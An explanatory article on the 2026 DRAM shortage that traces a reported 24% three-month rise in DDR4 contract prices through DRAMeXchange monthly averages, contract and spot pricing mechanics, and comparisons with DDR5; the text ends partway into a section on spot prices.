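# Why DDR4 memory rose 24% in three months during the 2026 AI shortage

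## What is DDR4, and how is memory priced?

DDR4 is a standard for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the fast working memory in which a computer, television or network router holds the data it is using. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in its own capacitor. The charge leaks, so the device has to refresh it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. Solid-state drives and memory cards use a different type of chip, NAND flash, which keeps data without power. DDR4 reached buyers in 2014, and its successor, DDR5, followed in 2021. Memory is sold at more than one price. Manufacturers and their large customers agree on the contract price, which for DDR4 rose 24% in three months of 2026, according to Barclays.

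### DDR4 and DDR5

DDR stands for "double data rate" because the memory transfers data twice in each clock cycle. In the fastest standard grade of DDR4, a 1,600 MHz clock allows 3,200 million transfers a second. Each transfer carries 64 bits, or 8 bytes, so a module can deliver at most 25.6 gigabytes a second (Lenovo Press, 2022). DDR5 starts at 4,800 million transfers a second. It also replaces the module's single 64-bit channel with two independent 32-bit channels and doubles the number of transfers in each burst.

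The DDR4 and DDR5 standards both come from JEDEC, an industry body with nearly 300 member companies. JEDEC published DDR4 in September 2012 (Engadget, *JEDEC announces final DDR4 RAM specification*, 2012), and the first products followed about two years later. It published DDR5 in July 2020. Desktop computers could use DDR5 from November 2021, when Intel put its 12th-generation Core processors on sale (Intel, 2021).

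A device built for DDR4 cannot use DDR5. DDR4 runs at 1.2 volts and DDR5 at 1.1, and a DDR5 module has its own voltage regulator, while a DDR4 module relies on the motherboard's. The two modules look alike and have the same number of pins, but Kingston, which makes memory modules, explains that the notch on a DDR5 module is in a different place, so it does not fit a DDR4 socket.

The harder obstacle is the memory controller, the circuit that issues commands to the memory. In a modern PC it is part of the processor, so the processor largely determines which memory the PC can use. Intel lists only DDR4 for its 8th to 11th generation desktop Core processors, either DDR4 or DDR5 for the 12th to 14th, and only DDR5 for the Core Ultra Series 2. Even when a processor accepts both, the motherboard usually has sockets for only one. Switching from DDR4 to DDR5 therefore requires a new motherboard and,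 for many machines, a new processor.

### Chips, modules and the companies that make them

Manufacturers measure chips in gigabits (Gb) and modules in gigabytes (GB). Eight gigabits make one gigabyte, so a 16 GB module has to hold 16 × 8 = 128 gigabits, which takes sixteen 8Gb chips or eight 16Gb chips. Kingston has sold both versions, the *KF432C16BB12A/16* with sixteen chips and the *KF432C16BB/16TR* with eight, at the same rated speed. The data sheets, like price lists, describe the 8Gb chip as "1G x 8" and the 16Gb chip as "2G x 8", meaning roughly one or two billion addresses with eight bits at each. Server DDR4 modules need more chips for the same capacity because they add 8 bits of error-checking data to every 64 bits of ordinary data, so a 16 GB server module made from these 8Gb chips would need eighteen.

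Analysts convert between chip prices and module prices, but the conversion is not exact. In April 2017 DRAMeXchange, the price-reporting division of the research firm TrendForce, expected the average contract price of a 4 GB DDR4 module to reach $27. I-Connect007's *Overall DRAM Market to See Upward Price Trajectory Through 2017* reports that DRAMeXchange converted this to about $3.06 per 4Gb chip. Eight such chips cost $24.48, and the other $2.50 or so presumably covers the circuit board, smaller parts and assembly. The two prices also don't always move together. In November 2025 TrendForce found that chips on the open market cost more per gigabit than finished modules of the same capacity.

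High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a more specialised kind of DRAM. Manufacturers stack the chips and place the stack beside an AI processor. HBM is priced separately, and TrendForce estimated in I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* that a version called HBM3e sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 in mid-2025. TrendForce calls all other DRAM "conventional DRAM".

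Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn. Together they had 87% of that quarter's market, which was worth about $193 billion. Their combined share was almost the same a quarter earlier, but the split between them can change a good deal. The Korea Times' *Samsung extends lead in global DRAM market with 39% share* (2026) put them at 39.4%, 24.9% and 23.3% for that earlier quarter. These are shares of all DRAM revenue, including HBM, so they are a poor guide to who makes DDR4. Smaller Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond matter more in DDR4 than their revenue suggests.

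### Contract, spot and retail prices

Most DRAM sells at a contract price, which DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* defines as the price a buyer and a seller agree on for a specific amount of memory over a specific future period. For PC memory, the sellers are DRAM manufacturers and the buyers are computer brands, known in the trade as PC OEMs. The FAQ puts the duration of a contract price at two weeks to a month, but TrendForce's market reports have long treated quarterly pricing as the norm and monthly deals as the exception.

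The spot price is the price of chips for immediate delivery. Module makers, distributors, brokers and system integrators trade at this price, as do computer brands and manufacturers when they need to fill a gap or clear a surplus. DRAMeXchange estimates that about 5–10% of manufacturers' output reaches this market, mostly through module makers such as Kingston and ADATA. It updates its spot prices three times a day, using quotes mainly from what it calls the secondary market, where traders resell chips that have already left the manufacturer. For thinly traded chips, it may consider bids and offers as well as completed sales. The spot price is normally above the contract price in a shortage and drops below it in a glut, sometimes to less than the sellers' own costs, as holders of surplus stock try to get rid of it.

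Spot prices tend to turn first because they can change within hours, while most contract prices wait for the next round of talks. In July 2021, the spot market for PC memory was already weakening while contract prices for the quarter were still rising 3–8%, according to a TrendForce release that TechPowerUp carried. But this pattern does not always hold. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) describes a month in which spot prices rose by almost a quarter on average while the contract price of an 8 GB DDR4 module fell from $28.50 to $25.50. The spot market was too small to absorb manufacturers' unsold stock, and contract buyers paid attention to that stock rather than the news that excited spot traders.

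Contract prices also influence spot prices. In early March 2026, TrendForce (2026) found that spot traders were holding back because talks on the next quarter's contracts had not yet begun. Three weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) attributed part of the weakness in spot prices to contract prices that had stayed flat that month. A change in the spot price is therefore some evidence about the next contract price, but not a forecast of it.

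The retail price is what consumers and small businesses pay in a shop. Shops can change it at any time, but it usually lags because a shop or computer maker first has to sell what it bought at the old price. The length of the lag depends on the product. A boxed memory module comes from a module maker that may buy some of its chips at spot, so its price should follow the spot market fairly closely. Notebook memory should lag longer, because it is bought under contract and then passes through the notebook maker's inventory. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (July 2026) still forecast that notebook prices would rise as costlier parts moved through those inventories. Competition and demand also affect retail prices, as tbreak points out, and a shop that cannot sell its stock may cut the price regardless of what its next delivery will cost.

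### How a contract price is negotiated

Each manufacturer makes its own offer to each large buyer, usually once a quarter, and the two often agree on a price only after the quarter has begun. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin_20250108* (2025) reports that on 8 January 2025, first-quarter talks were under way and PC makers were commonly asking for a 10% cut. In 2017, most second-quarter talks ended in the second half of April. Talks sometimes take longer. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2025* (2025) reports that some suppliers and PC makers closed some of their third-quarter deals in July and left others for August, although buyers had secured part of the DDR4 supply as early as June.

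Because of this calendar, the average contract price tends to jump in January, April, July or October, when the big deals close, and may then hardly move for two months. TrendForce's *Average PC DRAM Contract Price Jumped Over 20% Sequentially in October* (2016) reports that a 4 GB module went from $14.50 to $17.50 between September and October as manufacturers finished their talks with the largest PC makers. A flat month mid-quarter may mean only that no one was negotiating. A price change measured over three months will generally include one such jump, and a change measured over four or five months may include two.

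Manufacturers can also gain by delaying contract talks when prices are rising. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jan. 2026* (2026) reports that the Korean suppliers put off that quarter's talks to get better margins. In the last quarter of 2025, Micron's average selling price rose less than that of either Korean rival, which TrendForce attributed to Micron having negotiated sooner (Evertiq, 2026). When prices are falling, buyers prefer short commitments. TrendForce's *Prices for Some Contracts Adjusted Downward Twice in 4Q18* (2018) reports that late in 2018 a number of quarterly contracts gave way to monthly deals, and that in November the parties to some of them lowered the price twice, which was very rare in the industry.

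A long-term agreement covers a year or more. In the usual form, as Wccftech describes it, the customer signs for a year and the two sides review the price every quarter, so the agreement secures supply more than price. Some newer agreements last much longer and also limit the price. In its fiscal 2025 accounts, reproduced in EDGAR Tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, Micron described substantially all of its customer contracts as short-term, at fixed, negotiated prices. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Micron had signed 16 five-year agreements, which run to 2030. These are take-or-pay contracts, meaning the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants the chips. Each sets a minimum and a maximum price, with the maximum roughly equal to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Customers had put up $22 billion in cash deposits and letters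 of credit as security.

Such a ceiling protects the customer from further price rises, and a floor protects the manufacturer if prices fall. TrendForce estimated, in figures that udn published, that by late 2026 price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of all purchases by volume. It gave this as one reason to expect smaller increases in the fourth quarter. Buyers without an agreement have to pay the quarterly price, whatever it is.

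### How DRAMeXchange compiles its monthly average

Memory contracts are confidential, so DRAMeXchange collects prices by asking companies. Despite its name, it is not an exchange where these deals are visible. According to its *Price Information Center*, staff gather PC memory prices mainly by asking PC makers what they bought and manufacturers what they sold. They may also ask distributors and agents, and they check the answers against their own view of the market. Prices vary with the size of the order and the relationship between the two companies, so DRAMeXchange publishes only a high, a low and an average for each product. It publishes these monthly for PC, server and specialty DRAM, and quarterly for phone memory.

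The benchmark for DDR4 is the 8Gb chip in the 1G x 8 layout, which DRAMeXchange lists as a PC part. The 8Gb chip in the 512M x 16 layout appears in a separate list of specialty memory for televisions, cameras and similar devices. Both chips hold the same amount of data, but they are priced separately, so their prices can change by different percentages.

The average contract price is a survey estimate, and outsiders cannot recompute it because the underlying deals are secret. DRAMeXchange defines it as the average of all the prices and does not mention weighting by volume, so a small order may count as much as a very large one. The definition also excludes special deals between a manufacturer and a small group of strategic customers. By that wording, five-year agreements like Micron's would be left out, and the published price would reflect what PC makers pay in ordinary negotiations better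 than the average price of all the DRAM that manufacturers sell.

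## What exactly rose by 24%?

The 24% is almost certainly the rise in the average contract price of the benchmark 8Gb DDR4 chip, from $21 in June 2026 to $26 in September. Most reports mentioned only "DDR4" and "three months", so a reader has to infer the chip and the dates from DRAMeXchange's monthly averages, which fit the figure well. It is harder to say how well this chip's price represents DDR4 prices in general, or what buyers pay for memory.

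### From a bank's note to the headlines

Many English-speaking readers first saw the figure on 13 October 2026, in TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever, with DDR4 up 24%*. TechRadar took it from the technology site Wccftech, which got it from a post on X two days earlier. In that post, an account called 456X was passing on a research note by the British bank Barclays. The post, which the Romanian business site Financiarul reproduces, opens with Micron's supply and selling prices and an 8% jump in the spot price of DDR5. The price of DDR4 seems to have been a minor point until the technology press singled it out.

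iXBT's *Память DDR4 дорожает быстрее памяти DDR5*, from a Russian technology site, has the full set of Barclays price changes. Contract prices for DDR4 rose 4% in a month and 24% in three months. Those for DDR5 rose 3% and 20%. The only spot price in the set is the one for DDR5, up 8% in a month.

Some retellings mixed up the two markets. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported that DDR5 spot prices had risen 8% in a month and 20% in three months, combining the monthly change in one market with the three-month change in the other. The same sentence then mentioned DDR4 without naming a market. 东方财富网 carried the item as *巴克莱报告：DDR4现货三个月内涨24% 芯片降规格应对短缺引关注* (2026), a headline that presents the 24% as a rise in the spot price.

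Weekly spot prices count against the 24% being a rise in the spot price, but they don't rule it out. To gain 24% over the 13 weeks of a quarter, a price has to rise by an average of about 1.7% a week. TrendForce recorded a rise of 0.67% for mainstream DDR4 in its 19 August update and 1.78% in its 9 September update. In August, it also expected trading to stay thin for the rest of the quarter. There is stronger evidence that the 24% was a rise in contract prices, which match Barclays's numbers almost exactly.

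### Which three months?

DRAMeXchange's averages for the benchmark chip from June to October 2026 were as follows.

| Month (2026) | Average contract price | Change on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| June | $21 | double-digit rise |
| July | $24 | +14.3% |
| August | $25 | +4.2% |
| September | about $26 | about +4.0% |
| October | $27.50 | +5.8% |

The June and July prices come from the Korean broadcaster SBS and the August price from the newspaper 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo). The September price is calculated from October's. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives $27.50 for October, up 5.8% from September, which puts September at about $26 (27.50 ÷ 1.058 = 25.99). That is 4.0% above August, slightly less than August's 4.2% rise. This agrees with *D램·낸드 가격 9월에도 사상 최고…상승 속도는 주춤* (2026) in the Korean business daily 이데일리, which reported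 that September's average was a record but had risen by less than August's.

Both of Barclays's DDR4 figures then fall out of the table:

- three months, June to September: 26 ÷ 21 = 1.238, or +23.8%
- one month, August to September: 26 ÷ 25 = 1.040, or +4.0%

If this is right, the 24% covers the third quarter, from the June average to the September average. DRAMeXchange publishes each average at the end of the month, so September's was the latest available on 11 October. Financiarul gave the period as August to October, and iXBT also took October as the latest month, perhaps because the note came out in October. But October's average, published later, was 14.6% above July's and 5.8% above September's, and neither increase is close to what Barclays reported.

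The three months to August are a more plausible alternative, since August's monthly rise of 4.2% also rounds to 4%, but the chip's price rose too much over that period. 세계일보 describes June's increase as double-digit, so the chip cost at most about $19.10 in May. Its August price of $25 was at least 31% higher.

This remains an inference, since two matches on rounded percentages are good evidence but not proof. Barclays may have used another data provider, or a wider group of DDR4 products whose prices happened to move by the same amount.

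DDR5 prices allow a partial check. Fortune reports, and TechRadar repeats, a September contract price of $48 for a 16Gb DDR5 chip. If Barclays's increases of 3% and 20% end in that month, the chip cost about $46.60 in August and $40 in June. The price of exactly $40 is some evidence that they do, because DRAMeXchange's averages often land on round numbers, but we would need the actual June price to confirm it.

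The dates matter because the increase was uneven. The benchmark chip's price rose by $5, and $3 of that came in July, when manufacturers and PC makers were setting prices for the new quarter. After that, it rose by about 4% a month, so the average of 7% or 8% a month over the full three months overstated how fast prices were still rising in October. By the end of October, the three-month rise was down to 14.6% because it no longer included July's jump.

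The comparison with DDR5 made the story newsworthy, but DDR4 rose only slightly faster in this quarter. If the benchmark DDR4 chip had cost $25.20 in September instead of $26, its increase would have been 20%, the same as DDR5's. Over a longer period, DDR5 rose more. The 16Gb DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025, and by September 2026 its price had multiplied by 5.5. *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배* (이데일리, 2026) reports that the DDR4 benchmark multiplied by 4.4 in the year to August. The two periods are not identical, but the gap is wide enough that this probably doesn't change the order.

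### Why other estimates for the same quarter are lower

On 3 July, TrendForce's headline forecast was that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 13–18% in the third quarter, well below 24%. That category covers memory for servers, phones, graphics cards, PCs and household electronics. Long-term agreements held back price increases for some server memory. Phone makers had largely finished restocking, and TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) projects a rise of only 8–13% for their memory. The price of a single DDR4 chip could easily rise faster than the average for such a mixed group.

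The forecast for PC memory is a closer comparison. TrendForce first forecast a rise of 15–20%, then raised this to 18–23% by the end of August. By then, 세계일보 reports, most manufacturers and PC makers had agreed on their prices for the quarter. Barclays's figure of 20% for DDR5 is near the middle of the raised range, and its 24% for DDR4 is just above the top. This would make sense if PC makers were buying mostly DDR5, because PC memory prices would then mostly follow DDR5 prices.

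At the end of July, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026) described a stalemate. PC makers were resisting large increases because notebook shipments were falling, while memory manufacturers had little unsold stock and no need to compromise. The benchmark chip had already risen 14.3% that month, but TrendForce expected low-to-moderate price growth for the quarter as a whole. It later raised that forecast, which suggests that the manufacturers prevailed.

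The choice of dates can also move an estimate by several points, so a difference of that size between two estimates may mean very little. Barclays seems to have compared the last month of one quarter with the last month of the next. An analyst could also compare the average price over each quarter. For the benchmark chip, the third-quarter average was $25. The second-quarter average was at most about $19.40, because the price rose 5% in May and at least 10% in June, when it reached $21. By this method, the chip's price rose by at least 29%.

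Other research firms also found that prices rose more slowly than in the previous quarter. On 1 September the Chinese firm Sigmaintell put third-quarter price increases for some memory chips below 10%, according to 东方财富网's *机构统计存储芯片第三季度价格涨幅明显收窄 部分环比涨幅在10%以内* (2026). Its survey covered NAND flash as well as DRAM, so this does not contradict Barclays either.

Manufacturers' revenue from DRAM grew 24.5% in the third quarter, as MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports from TrendForce data. The similarity to the 24% for DDR4 is a coincidence. The revenue figure does not confirm the DDR4 figure, because it includes HBM and depends on how much manufacturers sold as well as the price.

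There are signs that 24% may be too low for DDR4 used outside PCs. On 8 July, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that the price of consumer DRAM, much of it DDR4 and older, would rise much more than that of server memory, while the price of PC memory would rise only slightly more. The strongest demand came from makers of networking equipment and of solid-state drives for data centres, who mainly wanted 8Gb and 16Gb chips. *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026), published the same day, linked the rising price of 8Gb DDR4 to a shortage of data-centre drives. DRAMeXchange's average covers PC memory, so it may not reflect a steeper increase for drive makers.

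### How well does the benchmark chip represent DDR4?

The benchmark covers one size of chip for one kind of customer, and the prices of other DDR4 chips do not always move with it. In March 2026, the benchmark did not change, but the average price of 4Gb DDR4 chips rose by more than 20%, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *Limited capacity and order shifts push consumer DRAM prices higher* (2026). A set-top box maker that buys 4Gb chips would have missed this increase if it had used the benchmark to judge its costs.

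Prices for the same type of memory also differed between suppliers. In April, TrendForce found that South Korean manufacturers were charging more for consumer DRAM on average than others, while Taiwanese manufacturers had started raising their prices more aggressively. It expected price differences between customers to narrow in the following quarter. An average increase of 24% could therefore include some buyers who were already paying high prices and saw little change, and others whose lower prices rose by half as they caught up. DRAMeXchange publishes a high and low price for each product, which give some idea of this spread, but the news reports omit them.

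TrendForce reported on 12 August that the increases were also shifting towards products and customers with more room to negotiate. A cloud company whose long-term agreement already fixes the range of prices has little room to negotiate, while a PC maker that agrees a new price each quarter has much more. The benchmark measures quarterly deals like the PC maker's, so for this reason alone it probably rose faster than the average price of memory in 2026.

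The benchmark is also unusually high, and manufacturers evidently sold a great deal of memory for much less. The chip averaged $25 in the third quarter, or about $3.13 per gigabit. The research firm Counterpoint put the average for all DRAM that quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, as TechRadar reports, which works out to $15.20 for eight gigabits. The average for ordinary memory alone may have been lower still, because Counterpoint's figure includes HBM, and one of the firm's analysts said in October that the newest version of HBM was heading towards $4 per gigabit.

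Buyers who had no contract and needed chips at once were at the other extreme. The component vendor Mobius Materials, in *inside the memory supercycle second act*, gives a spot price of $42.08 for the mainstream 8Gb DDR4 chip on 28 July, 75% above the July contract price of $24. As a vendor, Mobius has an interest in making the market look tight, though spot prices usually exceed contract prices in a shortage.

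### Why can a finished module cost less than its chips?

A module's price covers its chips, circuit board and assembly, plus the shop's margin, so a module should cost more than its chips. In autumn 2026, benchmark prices implied that it cost less. On 14 October, *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450* (Warwick, 2026) reported a price of $449.97 for a 32 GB kit of DDR5. Such a kit holds 256 gigabits, or sixteen 16Gb chips. The chips alone would have cost $768 at September's contract price of $48 each, so the kit was selling for 59% of the benchmark price of its chips.

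The gap is smaller for some products. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) gives an average price of $1,300 to $1,400 for 64 GB DDR5-6000 kits in September. Thirty-two chips at $48 come to $1,536, so these kits cost roughly 85–90% of the benchmark value of their chips. Warwick's kit may have been a cheap one. Even so, retail buyers were paying less per chip than the published contract price.

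Old stock must be part of the explanation. Kundu, in *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*, reports that distributors who had stockpiled memory early in the rally began to sell it off in the spring of 2026. But a $450 kit leaves only about $28 per chip, even if everything else in it were free. The DDR5 chip probably cost $40 in June, and TrendForce put the second-quarter rise for PC memory at 45–50%, so $28 is close to what the chip cost in the first quarter. To explain the kit's price, shops would have had to be selling chips bought six months or more earlier, which is possible for some sellers but seems unlikely for the whole market.

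Spot prices don't support chip size as another explanation for DDR4. A 16 GB module built from 16Gb chips would cost less than sixteen 8Gb benchmark chips if the larger chips were cheaper per gigabit. But in the spring a 16Gb DDR4 chip cost $74.10, or $4.63 per gigabit, while the $33.02 that Mobius Materials gives for the 8Gb chip in early March works out at $4.13. The 16Gb chip was itself scarce, and in September it was the DDR4 part for which TrendForce saw real orders. Chip size also cannot explain the DDR5 kits, since that comparison already uses 16Gb chips.

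Lower-grade chips are a more plausible explanation. According to TrendForce, PC makers were turning to lower-specification chips by July to control costs. If retail module makers did the same, a kit could be cheaper to build than the price of a standard chip implies. There is no public figure for how many kits contain such chips.

Few chips may also now sell at the benchmark price. As the largest manufacturers withdraw from DDR4, DRAMeXchange has fewer deals to survey, so one expensive contract could move the average more than it used to and make the DDR4 benchmark less reliable. This would not explain the DDR5 gap, however, because PC makers still buy DDR5 in large amounts. The most likely explanation is a mixture of old stock, cheaper grades and purchases on better terms than the surveyed ones, though nobody outside the trade can work out the proportions.

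The benchmark is a fair guide to the direction of shop prices, even if it is a poor guide to their level. Burke and colleagues found that the average price of the 32 GB DDR4 kits they sampled rose 294% in the year to September 2026, to almost four times what it had been, while the benchmark chip's price rose to 4.4 times its starting level over a nearly identical period. Shops can also react quickly. In early July, TechNews' *韓國記憶體模組零售價漲翻、DDR4 漲幅更勝 DDR5* (2026) reported that Samsung had raised its chip prices and that DDR4 modules in Korean shops had gone up by about 19% in a month, more than DDR5 modules. The benchmark rose 14.3% that month. For someone buying a module, the 24% is good evidence that DDR4 became much more expensive over the summer of 2026, but it may be several percentage points away from the increase that person paid.

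## How did the price of DDR4 get so high?

The contract price of the benchmark 8Gb DDR4 chip rose nearly 21-fold, from $1.35 in March 2025 to $28.00 in November 2026. It increased in 19 of those 20 months and did not change in the other. The largest percentage increases came in mid-2025, when the chip was still cheap. The 24% rise that made headlines in October 2026 was probably the smallest quarterly increase since the climb began.

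### The contract price month by month

The climb started from a low point. In November 2024 the chip's price fell by 20.59% to $1.35, according to The Asia Business Daily's *November DRAM and NAND Prices Fall Most Sharply This Year*, and it then stayed flat for four months (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on the starting point. The chip cost $2.90 when DRAMeXchange began tracking it in June 2016, and the November 2026 price is just under ten times that.

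DRAMeXchange's averages since April 2025 were as follows.

| Month | Average contract price | Change on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $1.65 | +22.2% |
| May 2025 | $2.10 | +27.3% |
| June 2025 | $2.60 | +23.8% |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | +50.0% |
| August 2025 | about $5.70 | about +46% |
| September 2025 | $6.30 | about +11% |
| October 2025 | $7.00 | +11.1% |
| November 2025 | $7.70–9.50 | at least +10% |
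| December 2025 | $8.47–10.45 | at least +10% |
| January 2026 | $11.50 | at least +10% |
| February 2026 | $13.00 | +13.0% |
| March 2026 | $13.00 | 0% |
| April 2026 | $16.00 | +23.1% |
| May 2026 | $20 | +25.0% |
| June 2026 | $21 | +5.0% |
| July 2026 | $24 | +14.3% |
| August 2026 | $25 | +4.2% |
| September 2026 | about $26 | about +4.0% |
| October 2026 | $27.50 | +5.8% |
| November 2026 | $28.00 | +1.8% |

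The figures up to July 2025 are from The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July* (2025), and those for September and October are from Jang's *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025). 莊 (2026), on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, gives the January 2026 price. The prices for the next three months are from 세계일보's *다시 오르는 PC용 D램 가격…낸드는 16개월 연속 상승* (2026), and the latest price is from Head Topics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* (2026).

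Three of the 2025 prices are estimates. 이데일리 reported that the August 2026 price of $25 was 4.4 times the price a year earlier, which puts August 2025 at about $5.70. The November and December 2025 prices can only be narrowed to a range. 세계일보 counted eleven double-digit rises in a row up to February 2026, so each month's price was at least 10% above the previous month's. Applying that minimum rise forward from October's $7.00 gives the lowest possible prices, and applying it backward from January's $11.50 gives the highest.

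That same article wrongly puts the 5% rise in May 2026 and a double-digit rise in June. *Memory Chip Prices Soar to Record High* (富, 2026) gives a price of $20 for May, up 25% from April, and 莊 reports the same jump from $16 to $20. The price then rose 5% to $21 in June.

The correction weakens the case that Barclays's 24% covers June to September. With the May price at $20, DDR4 rose 25% in the three months to August, not 31% or more. The 23.8% rise from June to September is still closer to Barclays's figure, but only slightly.

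### Five phases

The price rose fastest in the first phase, from April to August 2025, when it more than quadrupled. It increased by at least 22% every month. Manufacturers were ending DDR4 production and PC makers were buying ahead. July's price of $3.90 was still only the highest since October 2021, so for a while the rise looked like an ordinary recovery from a slump.

Monthly increases slowed to about 11% in September and October 2025, then averaged 18% between October and January 2026. By February the price had reached $13.00, the highest since tracking began, and the shortage had spread well beyond DDR4. Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that PC memory rose 38–43% in the last quarter of 2025, and its forecast of another 105–110% rise in the first quarter of 2026, which would be the largest quarterly rise on record.

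The DDR4 benchmark rose much less than that forecast, gaining at most 53% between December and March, or at most 62% between the two quarters' averages. Conventional DRAM as a whole rose by 93–98% that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026), so the forecast for PC memory was probably not far off. DDR5 must have accounted for most of that record quarter's increase.

The benchmark price did not move in March 2026. That may have had more to do with the quarterly calendar than with demand, because other old memory, including smaller DDR4 chips, was still getting more expensive. DDR3 and DDR2 prices rose by 20–40% that month, according to 아시아경제's *'부르는 게 값' 이젠 없어서 못 팔아요* (2026).

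The price then jumped from $13 to $21 in the second quarter, with $7 of that $8 coming in April and May. In April, TrendForce had forecast a calmer quarter, with PC memory rising 43–48%, because it thought PC makers, already paying more for other parts, could not absorb much more. It later put the actual rise for PC memory at 45–50%, close to its forecast, but DDR4's average price for the quarter was 52% above that of the first quarter.

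The price has been rising more slowly since July. In the months when new quarterly prices take effect, the chip gained $3 in April, $3 in July and only $1.50 in October. It gained another 50 cents in November. Head Topics attributes the slowdown to a weak PC market, in which computer makers are using more low-specification chips and buying less memory overall. 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) also points to weak PC demand.

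### How does the 24% quarter compare with earlier ones?

Measured from the last month of one quarter to the last month of the next, the benchmark's increases were as follows.

| Period | Price at start and end | Rise | Rise in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd quarter 2025 | $1.35 to $2.60 | 93% | $1.25 |
| 3rd quarter 2025 | $2.60 to $6.30 | 142% | $3.70 |
| 4th quarter 2025 and 1st quarter 2026 | $6.30 to $13.00 | 106% (44% a quarter on average) | $6.70 |
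| 2nd quarter 2026 | $13 to $21 | 62% | $8 |
| 3rd quarter 2026 | $21 to $26 | 24% | $5 |
| October and November 2026 | $26 to $28 | 8% | $2 |

Because the December price is missing, there is a little doubt about whether the third quarter of 2026 had the smallest rise. Even if the December price was at the top of its possible range, the first quarter's rise would have been 24.4%, compared with 23.8% for the third. The first quarter's rise could have been smaller only if 세계일보 had also miscounted the double-digit months. The rise certainly slowed from the second quarter to the third, as the quarterly averages also show: they rose by 52% and then by 32%.

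The chip's price rose by $5 in the quarter. That is more than the whole chip cost in July 2025, and a larger increase than in any earlier quarter except the previous one. A manufacturer that puts four of these chips in each device would have paid $20 more per device in September than in June, compared with an increase of $14.80 in the 2025 quarter when the price rose 142%. So buyers could find the increases harder to bear even as the percentages fell.

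Individual summer deals fit the average. Notebookcheck's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago* (2026) reports that some suppliers raised PC memory prices by 23–28% in their August contracts. The benchmark rose only 4.2% that month, so the 23–28% is presumably the increase over the previous quarter's contracts.

### Why does DDR4 cost more than DDR5?

DDR5 is newer and faster, so one might expect DDR4 to be cheaper. In September 2026 it cost more per gigabit:

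- DDR4: $26 ÷ 8 = $3.25
- DDR5: $48 ÷ 16 = $3.00

*DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* (이, 2026) gives a contract price of $52 for a 16Gb DDR4 chip in late September. That is also $3.25 per gigabit, so the difference of about 8% does not come from comparing chips of different sizes.

By then, DDR4 had cost more than DDR5 for over a year. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jun. 2025* (2025) predicted that DDR4 would overtake DDR5 in the third quarter of 2025, and The Asia Business Daily reported at the end of July that DDR4 was already about 4% more expensive. The supply of DDR4 was shrinking faster than the number of devices that needed it, and the owners of those devices could not switch to DDR5. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) reports that the price gap was still widening in November.

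Judging by chip prices, DDR4's premium over DDR5 was probably largest around then. In October 2025, DDR4 cost 87.5 cents per gigabit ($7.00 ÷ 8), 61% more than DDR5 at about 54 cents ($8.70 ÷ 16). DDR5 then caught up during the record first quarter. If a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $40 in June 2026, as Barclays's figures imply, the premium had fallen to 5%. It grew slightly over the summer.

DDR4's premium over DDR5 has been much larger on the spot market. In the spring of 2026, a 16Gb DDR4 chip cost $74.10, about twice as much as a 16Gb DDR5 chip at $37.20, according to Kundu. By 5 November the prices were $81.68 and $60.67, and the premium had fallen to 35%.

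In September, contract prices were 71% higher for DDR4 and 58% higher for DDR5 than Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit for all DRAM sold in the third quarter. Part of the difference is timing, since DDR4 averaged a lower $3.13 over the whole quarter. Much of the rest comes from price ceilings in long-term agreements, which hold down Counterpoint's average but have little effect on the benchmark contract prices.

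HBM has probably slowed the rise in the average price too, even though it used to be far more expensive than other memory. 서 explains in *D램값 급등에 엇갈린 점유율…삼성 오르고 SK하이닉스 내렸다* that manufacturers often agree on HBM prices for a year or longer, so these prices cannot quickly follow a surge in conventional DRAM prices. As a result, SK hynix, which depends most on HBM, fell from 28.8% to 24.9% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. HBM may have raised or lowered the average in the third quarter, depending on how much of it manufacturers delivered at old prices.

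### How far did spot prices run ahead of contract prices?

For most of the last months of cheap memory in 2025, there was little difference between the spot and contract prices of DDR4. In late September, TrendForce recorded a spot price of $5.95 for the 8Gb chip, slightly below that month's contract price. Three weeks later the two were almost equal.

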